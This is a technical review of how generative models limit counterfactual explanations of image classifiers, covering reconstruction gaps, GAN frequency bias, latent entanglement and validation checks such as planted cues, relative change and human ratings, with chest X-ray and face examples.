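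Three of the classifiers were barely worth explaining, with accuracies of 58% to 64%. EfficientNet's reported accuracy was 84%, but its figures don't fit the others. If a share $\pi$ of the test cases is high-risk, a classifier with precision $p$ and recall $r$ has an error rate of

$$e = \pi\left(1 - 2r + \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

The published figures give $\pi \approx 0.50$ for each of the three weaker classifiers, but 0.92 for EfficientNet. Unless Qi and colleagues calculated EfficientNet's figures differently, it can't have been tested on the same set of cases, so it's hard to know how good the best classifier was.

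Other researchers have moved away from StylEx's design. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticises StylEx for finding only a limited range of attributes and for working only on single subjects, such as a face or a leaf. It replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) keeps a StyleGAN but generates counterfactuals without the classifier. It edits an image in a quarter of a second and produced better images than earlier methods on three medical datasets. Its images alone can't show what a particular classifier uses, which is also true of a CycleGAN trained on labels.

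## What happens when the generator cannot draw the classifier's cue?

When a generator cannot draw a cue, the counterfactual leaves it out and looks no worse for it. Suppose a classifier scores three features of an image with weights 1, 0 and 3, so that $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_3$. In a chest X-ray, the features might be the width of the heart, the brightness of the ribs and a fine line at the edge of the lung. The generator can vary only the first two, $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, z_2, 0)$. An image with features (1, 0, 1) scores 4, but the generator's copy is (1, 0, 0), which scores 1. The latent gradient is

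$$J^\top g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving against this gradient shrinks the heart until the copy's score falls from 1 to 0. A viewer who saw this would conclude that the classifier relies on the heart. But the same change to the real image would only lower its score from 4 to 3. The line at the edge of the lung, which has three times the heart's weight, never appears in the counterfactual.

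The generator can produce every image whose third feature is 0, and no others, so it cannot exactly reproduce the real image. The missing cue shows up only in the reconstruction gap, $4 - 1 = 3$. Comparing the edited image with the unedited copy is the right way to measure the edit, but it does not show this gap.

### The gap in chest X-rays

Cohen and colleagues tested how much Latent Shift's autoencoder alone changes the classifiers' scores by passing X-rays through it without editing them. They used 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label. On average, scores fell by 0.12 for images with the finding and 0.04 for images without it. The largest fall was for JF Healthcare's classifier on X-rays with an effusion, where the average score fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The decision threshold was 0.5, so reconstruction alone moved that average across it.

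The gap varied considerably between classifiers. The table below, calculated from the published averages, shows how much higher the diseased images scored than the healthy ones, first on the original X-rays and then on the copies.

| Classifier and finding | Difference on originals | Difference on copies |
|---|---|---|
| JF Healthcare, effusion | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| JF Healthcare, cardiomegaly | 0.41 | 0.14 |
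| JF Healthcare, atelectasis | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| XRV-all, effusion | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| XRV-all, cardiomegaly | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| XRV-all, atelectasis | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| XRV-all, pneumothorax | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For JF Healthcare's classifier, copying with the autoencoder lowered the scores of diseased images and raised those of healthy ones, so the two groups nearly merged. The same autoencoder reduced the difference between the groups much less for XRV-all. A decoder that is adequate for one classifier may therefore be poor for another. These differences are not AUCs, and a classifier could still rank the copies correctly if copying had only compressed their scores. But a difference of 0.02 for atelectasis leaves very little for a counterfactual to explain.

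Latent Shift's maps for pneumothorax hardly overlapped with the doctors' outlines, possibly because the decoder had lost the fine line that marks a collapsed lung. But XRV-all separated the two groups of copies as well as it separated the originals, so the copies seem to have kept the cue it used. This makes that explanation somewhat less likely, and fits the radiologist's suspicion that the classifier was responding to chest tubes.

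### What the gap can and cannot reveal

A large gap shows that copying changed something the classifier responds to, but not what changed. The copy may have lost a lesion, or it may just be blurrier than the X-rays the classifier was trained on.

The difference between the original and the copy, $x - G(E(x))$, can help narrow this down. In the three-feature example, it is (0, 0, 1). Adding this difference back to the copy one region at a time, and running the classifier each time, would show which region restores the lost score. The joins between regions could also affect the score, so the result would need checking with differently shaped regions.

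A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The generator copies an image without the lung line, (1, 0, 0), perfectly, so including many such images makes the average gap small. Two missing cues can also cancel each other out if one raises the score and the other lowers it.

The generator might also draw the cue in every image. If nearly all the training X-rays carry a marker letter, the generator could learn to add one to every picture, $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, z_2, 1)$. An X-ray with the letter then has no gap, even though no edit can remove the letter. A gap appears only for X-rays without the letter, where the copy (1, 0, 1) scores 3 points more than the original (1, 0, 0). The gap tests only whether a copy contains the right cues, but a counterfactual also requires that the generator can change them.

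### Objects that disappear

In *Explaining in Style*, an ordinary GAN drew only healthy retinas, and no edit changed any of the classifier's predictions. Such a complete failure is obvious, but a partial one is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. On leaves, the ordinary GAN could still flip the classifier's prediction for more than half of the images, so a user would have found several attributes that changed predictions and had no reason to suspect that others were missing.

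In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for partial failures of this kind in GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and compared how much of the picture each kind covered. The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. A StyleGAN trained on bedrooms matched the real photographs much better than two older GANs, but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

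*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* summarises the comparison using the formula for Fréchet inception distance, with pixel counts for each object in place of a recognition network's features. The bedroom StyleGAN scored 23, compared with 85 for a Progressive GAN and 428 for the oldest of the three models. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by about 6, so even the StyleGAN's omissions were larger than sampling error.

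Bau and colleagues also wanted to see what happened to these objects in individual photographs. This requires a good reconstruction of each photograph, and a bad one can come from either the generator or the method used to find the latent code. With a 15-layer Progressive GAN, the usual methods could not recover even images that the GAN had produced, for which a perfect code existed.

Their solution was to search for the input to a later layer. They split the generator into early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a final part $G_f$:

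$$G(z) = G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))), \qquad \operatorname{range}(G) \subset \operatorname{range}(G_f).$$

$G_f$ can produce every image that $G$ can, so $G$ cannot draw any object that $G_f$ cannot. The search over inputs to $G_f$ recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so when a person was missing from the copy of a real photograph, the search probably did not cause the omission. This is not quite a proof, because the search penalises inputs that differ much from what the early layers would produce, and it might have missed a better input.

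The generators left some objects out rather than blurring or distorting them, and the scenes still looked plausible. Sometimes they also substituted something familiar, as when a bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. An X-ray generator that behaved this way could erase a pacemaker and still produce a convincing chest image. Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions, since the church generator left out people even though they were more common than some objects it did draw.

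The same method could help interpret a reconstruction gap. If the gap remains when $G_f$ makes the copy, the cue is probably outside the generator's range. If the gap closes, the encoder or the early layers caused it, but the full generator may still be unable to draw the cue because $G_f$ has a wider range.

Segmentation can detect that an object is missing only if its labels cover that object, which seriously limits the search for unknown shortcuts. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the labels with 32,000 visual concepts that a network had learned by itself. They compared how strongly each concept appeared in real images and in images generated from the same captions. In images from four text-to-image models, they found too few bird feeders and DVD discs, and too many palm trees and wood-grain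 backgrounds. A similar comparison for X-rays would probably need concepts learned from medical images.

Training the generator on more varied images doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues studied bird classifiers using a VQ-GAN trained on a broad collection of photographs, and it had difficulty altering features of the birds. They think this was probably because its training images covered so many subjects. They also warn that bias in a counterfactual method can prevent it from revealing spurious features.

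### Details that are too fine

Some cues lie in an image's spatial frequencies rather than in objects. An image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change every few pixels and carry sharp edges and grain. The power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency.

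Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, found that several GANs trained on faces got the high end of this spectrum wrong. The error was large enough for a simple classifier to detect generated faces from the spectrum alone, with up to 100% accuracy. They blamed the way generators enlarge images. A generator starts with a small grid and repeatedly doubles its size, and one common method puts zeros between the existing values. A flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes

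$$1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^j \;\text{ at position } j = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The flat row now contains a wave that alternates at every pixel, which later layers have to remove. The other common method fills the gaps by averaging neighbouring values, which leaves too little fine detail. In a small autoencoder, Durall and colleagues could not correct either error with one layer of 3-by-3 filters, even after adding a loss that compared spectra. Three layers of 5-by-5 filters removed most of the error.

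Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, showed that the error is avoidable. They changed only the last enlargement step, averaging or copying neighbouring values instead of inserting zeros, and the mismatch disappeared in 22 of 24 experiments. The standard versions of CycleGAN and StarGAN insert zeros, so translation methods built on them may have the same problem.

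The enlargement step isn't the only cause. StyleGAN2 uses averaging, yet in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) identified its images from the spectrum 92% of the time for cats and dogs and 99% of the time for faces. They traced part of the problem to the discriminator, which could detect high frequencies when they were strong but struggled when they were faint. The generator therefore gets little training signal to reproduce faint cues. Adding a second discriminator that examined only the spectrum reduced the detection rate for dogs to 66%, but it also made the images less realistic as measured by Fréchet inception distance, which rose from 7.4 to 12.1.

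Natural images contain little high-frequency power, so GANs might reproduce fine detail poorly only because their training images have little of it. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020) tested this in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* by reversing the sign of every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, which swaps low and high frequencies without losing information. They trained GANs on the altered faces and undid the swap before measuring the results. StyleGAN2's Fréchet inception distance worsened from 6 to 344, although a Progressive GAN's worsened only from 9 to 23. The altered faces had plenty of high-frequency power, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation.

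Part of the reason is the size of the filters. For a filter $k$ pixels wide in a layer $d$ pixels wide, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal derive the correlation between the filter's responses at two diagonally neighbouring frequencies:

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/d)}.$$

With $k = 5$, this is 0.23 in a layer 8 pixels wide and 0.995 in one 128 pixels wide. Only the wide outer layers can properly control the finest details, but their filters can barely change one frequency without changing its neighbours.

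More recent work suggests these difficulties persist. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) finds that images from Progressive GAN and StyleGAN differ from real ones mainly at high frequencies. Diffusion models have related problems, though researchers disagree about which frequencies are affected. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) finds that the differences from real images are larger at higher frequencies, while *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds the most relevant differences at middle and low frequencies. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that images from Nanobanana-Pro, a recent model, match real ones at low frequencies but have too much high-frequency power.

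A spectrum averaged over thousands of images reveals little about any particular cue. Two very different pictures can have the same spectrum, and a generator could produce a realistic amount of grain while putting every detail in the wrong place. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, come closer to measuring the information a classifier needs. They trained classifiers on images from 13 text-to-image models, tested them on real photographs, and compared them with classifiers trained on real images. The performance gap was much larger for classifiers limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels than for classifiers given only depth maps, which show shape without texture. So the generated textures carried less usable information about what was in the picture than the generated shapes did.

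### Which cues are most at risk?

The generator may fail to reproduce fine lines and small lesions because they involve few pixels and high frequencies. It may also change texture, even when the result looks realistic. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner leaves a distinctive grain, which a classifier learns to associate with disease. If the generator replaces the grain in every X-ray with its own, all the copies will seem to come from the same scanner, and no edit could show that the classifier relies on the grain. The classifier's scores would fall for that hospital's patients and rise for everyone else's. JF Healthcare's scores changed in a similar pattern, although losing genuine signs of disease would also produce it.

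Generators are much less likely to miss cues such as colour and exposure. These cues affect many pixels, so a copy with the wrong exposure has a large reconstruction error. They are also low-frequency, and generators usually reproduce low frequencies well. When a whole-image cue is missing from an explanation, the search or the display is a more likely cause than the generator.

Google's medical study of StylEx narrowed its search by leaving out the 2,048 coarsest StyleSpace coordinates. In a standard StyleGAN2, these coordinates control the 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 layers and the first of the two 16-by-16 layers. On a 512-by-512-pixel X-ray, one cell of a 16-by-16 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so these layers probably control the patient's position and rotation and the overall shape of the chest. A classifier could well use positioning as a shortcut, as with portable X-rays.

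The reconstruction gap can't detect a cue that the search has excluded in this way. The generator can draw the cue and the copy contains it, so the gap may be zero even though no explanation will show the cue. Later layers can make up for some of the loss, and the study found exposure and an enlarged heart without the coarse coordinates. But the effect of the discarded coordinates on the classifier's score is still worth measuring, even if the pictures are too strange to show to a doctor. A large effect would at least be a warning to users that the classifier responds to something coarse.

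### Why a matching score is not enough

Training the generator for a specific classifier is the most direct remedy, because it penalises the generator for leaving out cues the classifier uses. StylEx drew exudates in retinal images, which is good evidence that its generator had learned at least one real cue.

But the generator can also close the gap without drawing the missing cue. In the three-feature example, suppose training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus $\mu$ times the squared gap, and the generator responds by changing the width of the heart, $a$:

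$$\min_a\; (a-1)^2 + \mu(a-4)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+4\mu}{1+\mu}.$$

The line is missing for every value of $a$, so its constant error doesn't affect the answer. With $\mu = 1$, the heart becomes 2.5 times its true width and the gap falls from 3 to 1.5. A larger $\mu$ would shrink the gap further and make the heart wider. In a real system the discriminator would reject a heart this wide, but it might accept one that is only slightly too wide.

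An invisible pattern can close the gap with less reconstruction error. Suppose the classifier is also accidentally sensitive to a faint pattern of pixels, with a weight of 100. Adding 0.03 of this pattern raises the copy's score by 3, which closes the gap, and adds only 0.0009 to the squared reconstruction error. Widening the heart enough to do the same would add 9. Training on these two losses therefore favours the pattern. CycleGAN hides information in its images, which shows that generators can learn to produce such patterns.

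The copy now scores 4, as it should, but the line is still missing. If an edit shrinks the heart and removes the pattern, the score falls by 4. The pattern accounts for three of those points, but the viewer can see only the heart change.

The first classifier's scores alone can't show whether the generator has reproduced the lesions. Doctors could mark the lesions in the original images and the copies, without knowing which are which, to see whether the same lesions appear in the same places. A second classifier, trained separately on the same task, could also score both sets. If the first classifier gives the copies the same scores as the original images but the second doesn't, the generator may have learned a pattern that works only on the first. Agreement between the classifiers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because some adversarial patterns fool several classifiers and the second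 classifier may rely on different cues.

### Larger codes, better encoders and finer grids

Enlarging the bottleneck widens the range of images the generator can produce. With a third latent number for the lung line, the generator in the example could copy every image perfectly, and the latent gradient would become (1, 0, 3). But a larger bottleneck also lets through more of the classifier's accidental sensitivities, the trade-off Cohen and colleagues encountered with Latent Shift.

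Cohen and colleagues chose the bottleneck size and other settings of their autoencoder to represent the diseases they were studying, and they caution that it may represent other diseases less well. It may also represent shortcuts less well, because someone tuning an autoencoder can check that the heart and lungs look right but can't check for a cue that nobody has thought of.

A better encoder helps only if the generator can already draw the cue. Replacing the encoder is still a sensible first step, because it is usually easier than replacing the generator and the encoder's mistakes can look just like the generator's limits.

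Raising the resolution helps a GAN reproduce fine detail. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal give the example of a bird whose feathers alternate between black and white 64 times across the picture. At 128 pixels wide, each cycle takes up two pixels, the finest pattern the grid can hold. At 1,024 pixels, each cycle takes up 16, which is much easier for a GAN. They describe this as escaping the bias rather than curing it, since a StyleGAN2 trained on snowflake patterns at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels still reproduced low frequencies better than high ones. Training at high resolution also takes far more computation. For a classifier that takes small images, one could generate large images and shrink them, as long as large originals are available for training.

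### Reporting the gap

None of these remedies guarantees that every cue is within the generator's range, so the gap should appear beside each explanation. It takes only three scores, for the original, the unedited copy and the counterfactual $x'$:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \underbrace{f(x) - f(G(E(x)))}_{\text{lost in copying}} + \underbrace{f(G(E(x))) - f(x')}_{\text{changed by the edit}}.$$

For the X-ray in the example, the scores are 4, 1 and 0. Copying accounts for three points of the change and the visible edit for one, so the viewer can see that the heart explains only a small part of the change. Logits are preferable to probabilities here, as they are for other measures of effect.

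The gap should be averaged separately for images with and without the disease, since falls in the classifier's score in one group can cancel rises in the other. If the gap comes from a cue the generator cannot draw, discarding images with a large gap before explaining the classifier removes the ones in which it was using that cue.

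## Does a discovered attribute belong to the classifier or the generator?

If a generator can't draw a cue that the classifier uses, the viewer won't see it. The generator can also make visible changes that the classifier ignores. For example, suppose a classifier's score depends only on the first feature of an image, $f(x) = x_1$, and the generator has learned that the second feature always changes twice as much as the first, $G(z) = (z, 2z)$. Raising the latent variable $z$ by 1 changes the image by (1, 2) and the score by 1. The viewer mainly sees the change in the second feature, which doesn't affect the score.

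This problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction gap. If real images keep the same ratio, as (1, 2) and (3, 6) do, the generator copies them perfectly. A generator with a wider range can have the same problem. With a second latent number that changes only the second feature, $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, 2z_1 + z_2)$, the generator can draw any combination of the two features. But the latent gradient of $f$ is (1, 0), so Latent Shift would still change only $z_1$, which changes the image by (1, 2). StylEx, which tries one coordinate at a time, would also select $z_1$. Changing the first feature alone would require raising $z_1$ by 1 and lowering $z_2$ by 2, and neither method looks for that combination.

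The second latent number does make the error detectable. Moving $z_2$ alone changes the second feature and leaves the score where it was.

### Where an attribute can come from

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, edited faces with StyleGAN2 to test gender classifiers. When they lengthened a man's hair, the generator sometimes added a beard. If a latent-space explanation of a classifier showed the same two changes, the beard might be there because the classifier responds to beards. It might also be there because long-haired men in the generator's training photographs often had beards, or because the same latent variables happen to affect both hair length and beards, even if the two are unrelated in the data. Balakrishnan and colleagues could not tell whether the training data or their method had produced the beards.

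A correlation in the data is the hardest source to attribute to one network, because it can affect the counterfactual image through either the classifier or the generator. A classifier trained on similar photographs may also have learned to use beards, in which case the beard belongs in the explanation, or it may equally have learned to ignore them, in which case the correlation comes only from the generator.

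### Changing the classifier and keeping the generator

An attribute that comes from the classifier should change when the classifier does. Cohen and colleagues ran a severe version of this check on Latent Shift, using a design that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each replacement, they recomputed the heatmaps for 40 X-rays and measured their rank correlation with the originals. The autoencoder stayed the same throughout, so maps that mostly reflected it would have stayed similar.

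As more of the network was randomized, Latent Shift's maps lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those of the three other methods tested. Guided Backprop's maps stayed very similar even after a large part of the network had become random, so they depended little on what the classifier had learned.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this check as necessary for any explanation method, but it isn't sufficient. For example, the generator $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, 2z_1, z_2)$ produces three features. For the classifier $f(x) = x_1$, Latent Shift changes the image by (1, 2, 0). If randomising the weights happens to produce $f(x) = x_3$, the change becomes (0, 0, 1). The two changes have no features in common, so the method passes, even though the largest change in the original explanation is to $x_2$, which the classifier ignores. How quickly the resemblance drops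 as layers are randomised is also a poor way to rank methods. Random noise seeded with the classifier's weights would explain nothing, yet it would lose all resemblance to the original pattern as soon as the first layer was randomised.

The textbook describes a variant that would be harder for a latent-space method to pass. A classifier is trained on randomly shuffled labels, and its explanations should no longer show what distinguishes the real classes. A generator that always widens the heart and darkens the image together might still do so for a classifier that had learned nothing about disease.

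Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested diffusion models on seven classifiers, one of them an untrained network. None of the images generated for the untrained network reached the target class. This is weak evidence, because success was measured by that network's own labels, which mean very little. In their standard setup, the attributes that changed also depended on a third network, a separate classifier hardened against adversarial changes. Its gradient replaced that of the classifier being explained, after being adjusted to lie within 30 degrees of it.

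Comparing two trained classifiers is more useful in practice. When Latent Shift's heart maps for JF Healthcare's classifier and XRV-all differed on the same X-ray, the difference had to come from the classifiers, but the decoder still determined what it looked like. In the three-feature example, a classifier that uses $x_1$ and one that uses $x_3$ produce different pictures, and a viewer comparing them would wrongly conclude that the first uses $x_2$.

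### Planting a cue

Another check is to build a classifier with a known cue and see whether the explanation reveals it. In their 2023 paper on counterfactual alignment, Cohen and colleagues took a classifier that detects smiles and added part of the output of one that detects arched eyebrows:

$$f_{biased}(x) = f_{smiling}(x) + 0.3\,f_{eyebrows}(x).$$

They used Latent Shift to lower the score of the original smile classifier on a photograph, did the same for the biased one, and measured how much each edit changed the eyebrow classifier's output. Their measure is the relative change. If $f_b$ is the classifier under study and $f_m$ is the one used for measuring, then

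$$R = \frac{f_m(G(z_\lambda)) - f_m(G(z))}{f_b(G(z_\lambda)) - f_b(G(z))}.$$

Both differences are measured from the unedited copy, so the reconstruction gap doesn't affect them. A value of 1 means the two outputs fell by the same amount, 0 means the measuring classifier's output didn't change, and a negative value means it rose. Values can exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues chose the relative change over a correlation because correlations gave false alarms. Suppose an edit lowers $f_b$ from 0.90 to 0.30 and $f_m$ from 0.50 to 0.49, with the two decreases staying proportional throughout. The correlation between $f_b$ and $f_m$ along the edit is 1, but the relative change is only 0.01/0.60, or about 0.02.

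The relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one, where the eyebrows visibly changed. The low figure shows that the autoencoder could remove this person's smile without altering the eyebrows, so the planted cue must have caused the change seen with the biased classifier.

Relative change measures how far another classifier's output moved, so it can be large even for a cue that has little weight in the biased classifier. The figure for eyebrows is 0.97, but the eyebrow term has a weight of 0.3, so it accounted for 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the biased score. The smile accounted for the other 71%.

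The pixel search by Wachter and colleagues, when applied to the biased classifier, covered the face in small swirls. These lowered the smile prediction but left the eyebrow prediction unchanged, even though the classifier was known to use eyebrows.

The experiment is close to a best case for Latent Shift, because the measuring classifier was the same one that Cohen and colleagues had planted. All their face classifiers also share every layer except the last, so a faint pattern that disturbed the shared layers could change several outputs at once. Agreement between the classifiers therefore isn't independent evidence of a visible change.

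### Relative changes in real classifiers

Cohen and colleagues conclude that two classifiers share features if a counterfactual for one changes the output of the other. The two-feature generator is a counterexample. A counterfactual for the classifier $f_b(x) = x_1$ that raises the latent number by 1 raises $f_b$ by 1 and the second classifier, $f_m(x) = x_2$, by 2. The relative change is therefore 2, although the classifiers have no feature in common.

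This matters for one of their main findings on celebrity photographs. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the training data, but lowering the pointy-nose score also lowered the smile score, with an average relative change of 0.29 in one set of test images. They attribute this link to the classifier, but an autoencoder that couldn't reshape a nose without moving the mouth would give a similar number. Repeating the measurement with an autoencoder trained separately on different photographs would help, because if the link disappeared, the classifier alone could not explain it.

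The reverse case was "big nose" and "male", which were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions. Lowering the big-nose score left the male score unchanged (a relative change of 0.00), from which Cohen and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't exploit the correlation. However, lowering the male score did reduce the big-nose score, with a relative change of 0.24.

To see how both numbers can arise, let $g_b$ and $g_m$ be the two classifiers' pixel gradients and $J$ the decoder's Jacobian. For small edits,

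$$R \approx \frac{(J^\top g_m)\cdot(J^\top g_b)}{\lVert J^\top g_b \rVert^2}.$$

Swapping the classifiers leaves the numerator of this fraction unchanged, so only the denominator can make the two directions differ. If the male classifier is very confident, its probability has a tiny gradient. Its score then hardly changes when another classifier's score guides the edit, so the relative change is near zero. When the male score guides the edit, the relative change is further from zero because the denominator is the male classifier's own tiny squared gradient. The published table fits this explanation. When the other 12 classifiers guided the edits, the relative change in the male score was within 0.01 of zero for nine of them, including the one for heavy make-up. In the other direction, lowering the male score raised the make-up score, with a relative change of −0.20.

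The formula can't explain everything, because the real edits were large and each classifier had its own set of test images. But the zero for big noses is doubtful evidence of independence, and recomputing it with logits would be a simple check. The 0.24 could mean that the gender classifier uses nose size, or that the autoencoder draws smaller noses whenever it makes a face look less masculine.

The distinction matters in practice because Cohen and colleagues also used relative change to correct classifiers. They added a multiple of the big-nose score to each of 12 classifiers and adjusted the multiple until the relative change was close to zero. This worked for ten classifiers, including the male classifier, whose link to big noses fell from 0.24 to 0.00. But if the autoencoder had caused the link, this correction would have added a new bias to the classifier to cancel out a fault in the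 autoencoder.

### Bird classifiers before and after training against a shortcut

Comparing versions of a classifier avoids some of this ambiguity, because the autoencoder is the same for each. Cohen and colleagues made this comparison on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Their baseline classifier had learned to use the background. GroupDRO, a training method that reduces the error on the worst-performing combinations of bird and background, requires a background label for each training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) works without these labels by training a classifier, then giving the images it got wrong more weight in a second round of training.

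| Training method | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The paper's summary wrongly lists JTT among the methods for which counterfactual alignment detected a reduction in spurious correlations. In the paper's results, JTT's link to water rose from 0.35 to 0.42. This rise supports the measure, because JTT also had a slightly lower AUC than the baseline on test images chosen so that the background points to the wrong answer. The relative changes put the three classifiers in the same order as the AUCs, although three classifiers are too few to show that this will usually happen.

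GroupDRO's remaining 0.25 is harder to interpret because the classifier may still use the background to some extent, or the autoencoder, which handled birds poorly, may change the water when it changes the bird.

Cohen and colleagues describe two ways in which the measuring classifier can mislead. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both lower their scores when they detect a beach. A counterfactual that lowers the cow score may add a beach, which also lowers the chicken score. A reader going by the classifiers' names would wrongly think that the cow classifier had something to do with chickens. The measure can also miss a real link. If a cow classifier relies only on whether there is a beach, and a beach classifier relies only on whether there is a cow, changing the beach has no effect on the beach classifier, and the relative change is 0.

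A similar problem could affect the Waterbirds results. The researchers trained their water and land classifiers on the same benchmark, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Cohen and colleagues recommend measuring each concept with several classifiers trained on different datasets, and having experts look at the images.

### Measuring with people

Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to describe the generated faces rather than using a classifier, whose own biases would have affected the test. From labels for 5,000 faces, they fitted a latent direction to each attribute and then adjusted the directions to reduce overlap. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine before this adjustment, but not afterwards in the examples they show.

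They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter and darker skin, shorter and longer hair, and male and female appearance, with the rest of the face kept as constant as possible. People rated all the images too, because the generator didn't always produce what the researchers had asked for. In one set, for example, raters saw a man where the generator was meant to produce a woman. The two rounds took about ten hours and required 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total.

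The ratings make it possible to correct for unintended changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a gender classifier makes an error ($e = 1$) from all the rated attributes $a_j$:

$$\log\frac{P(e=1)}{P(e=0)} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j a_j.$$

Each $\beta_j$ estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held constant. In the two-feature example, suppose one edit changes the features by (1, 2), another changes them by (1, 1), and both raise the score by 1. Then $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$, so $\beta_2 = 0$ and the second feature has no effect on the score. If every edit changes the features in the ratio 1 to 2, the equations determine only $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2$, and no regression can separate the two effects. Regression can therefore correct for entanglement if it varies from image to image.

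In an earlier kind of test, which used photographs of members of parliament, Balakrishnan and colleagues' two classifiers made most of their errors on women with darker skin, as commercial systems had done. On the generated faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all mattered. The researchers think hair length explains the difference, because hardly any of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so errors caused by short hair looked like errors caused by darker skin.

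Their regression gives a causal effect only if its form fits the data, it includes every relevant attribute, and none of the included attributes is caused by the one under study. After collecting the ratings, they found a possible violation. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women in particular, the group on which they did worst in real photographs, so the earrings may have hidden part of an effect of skin colour. The evidence that skin colour has no effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that hair length matters.

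*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which uses generated faces in a similar way, points out another weakness of human raters. Two faces made from the same starting point can have almost identical hair, so raters may take them for the same person. People also can't rate a pattern too faint to see, whereas another classifier might respond to it. Väth and colleagues use a committee of other classifiers to check whether a counterfactual really looks like the target class, but those classifiers learned from the same dataset as the one under study and may share its shortcuts.

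### Checking each edit separately

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that a single move straight across a classifier's decision boundary changes hair colour, make-up and gender together. Their system builds such checks into the search. It moves one learned component of the image at a time, and counts an edit as verified only if the new image flips the real classifier's prediction and the intended component has measurably changed.

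They used it on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. The component most active in the photographs represented trains in general, which doesn't help explain the classifier's choice. When they searched for verified flips, they found a component for rail tracks with 40 flips. The images also showed that its automatic label, "tracks", was too broad, because the component represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

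Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier to stop using this component. Average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. The gain is small, but it is useful evidence because it comes from the classifier's accuracy and not from how convincing the edited images look. The verification confirms that the intended component changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

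### Counterfactuals made without the classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* describes a method that does not use the classifier. It starts with two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and a StyleGAN2 generator $G$ trained on them. An encoder turns each image into a latent code, and a second network splits the code into a common part $c$, which represents what the two sets share, and a salient part $s$, which represents what distinguishes them. If $x$ is a healthy scan and $y$ is one with a tumour, $G(c_x + s_y)$ should show the healthy patient's brain with a tumour.

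Training mainly requires that the two parts add up to the original code, that a discriminator cannot tell from $c$ which set a scan came from, and that another network cannot predict $s$ from $c$. The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier could identify a scan's set 95% of the time from the salient part and 58% of the time from the common part, for which 50% would be ideal.

The researchers then tested the images on a tumour classifier that had not been used to make them. Adding a tumour flipped the classifier's prediction in 95.3% of cases, and removing one flipped it in 91.4%. ACE, a diffusion method guided by the classifier, reached 97.7% and 89.5%. The images made without the classifier therefore flipped its prediction about as often as ACE's did.

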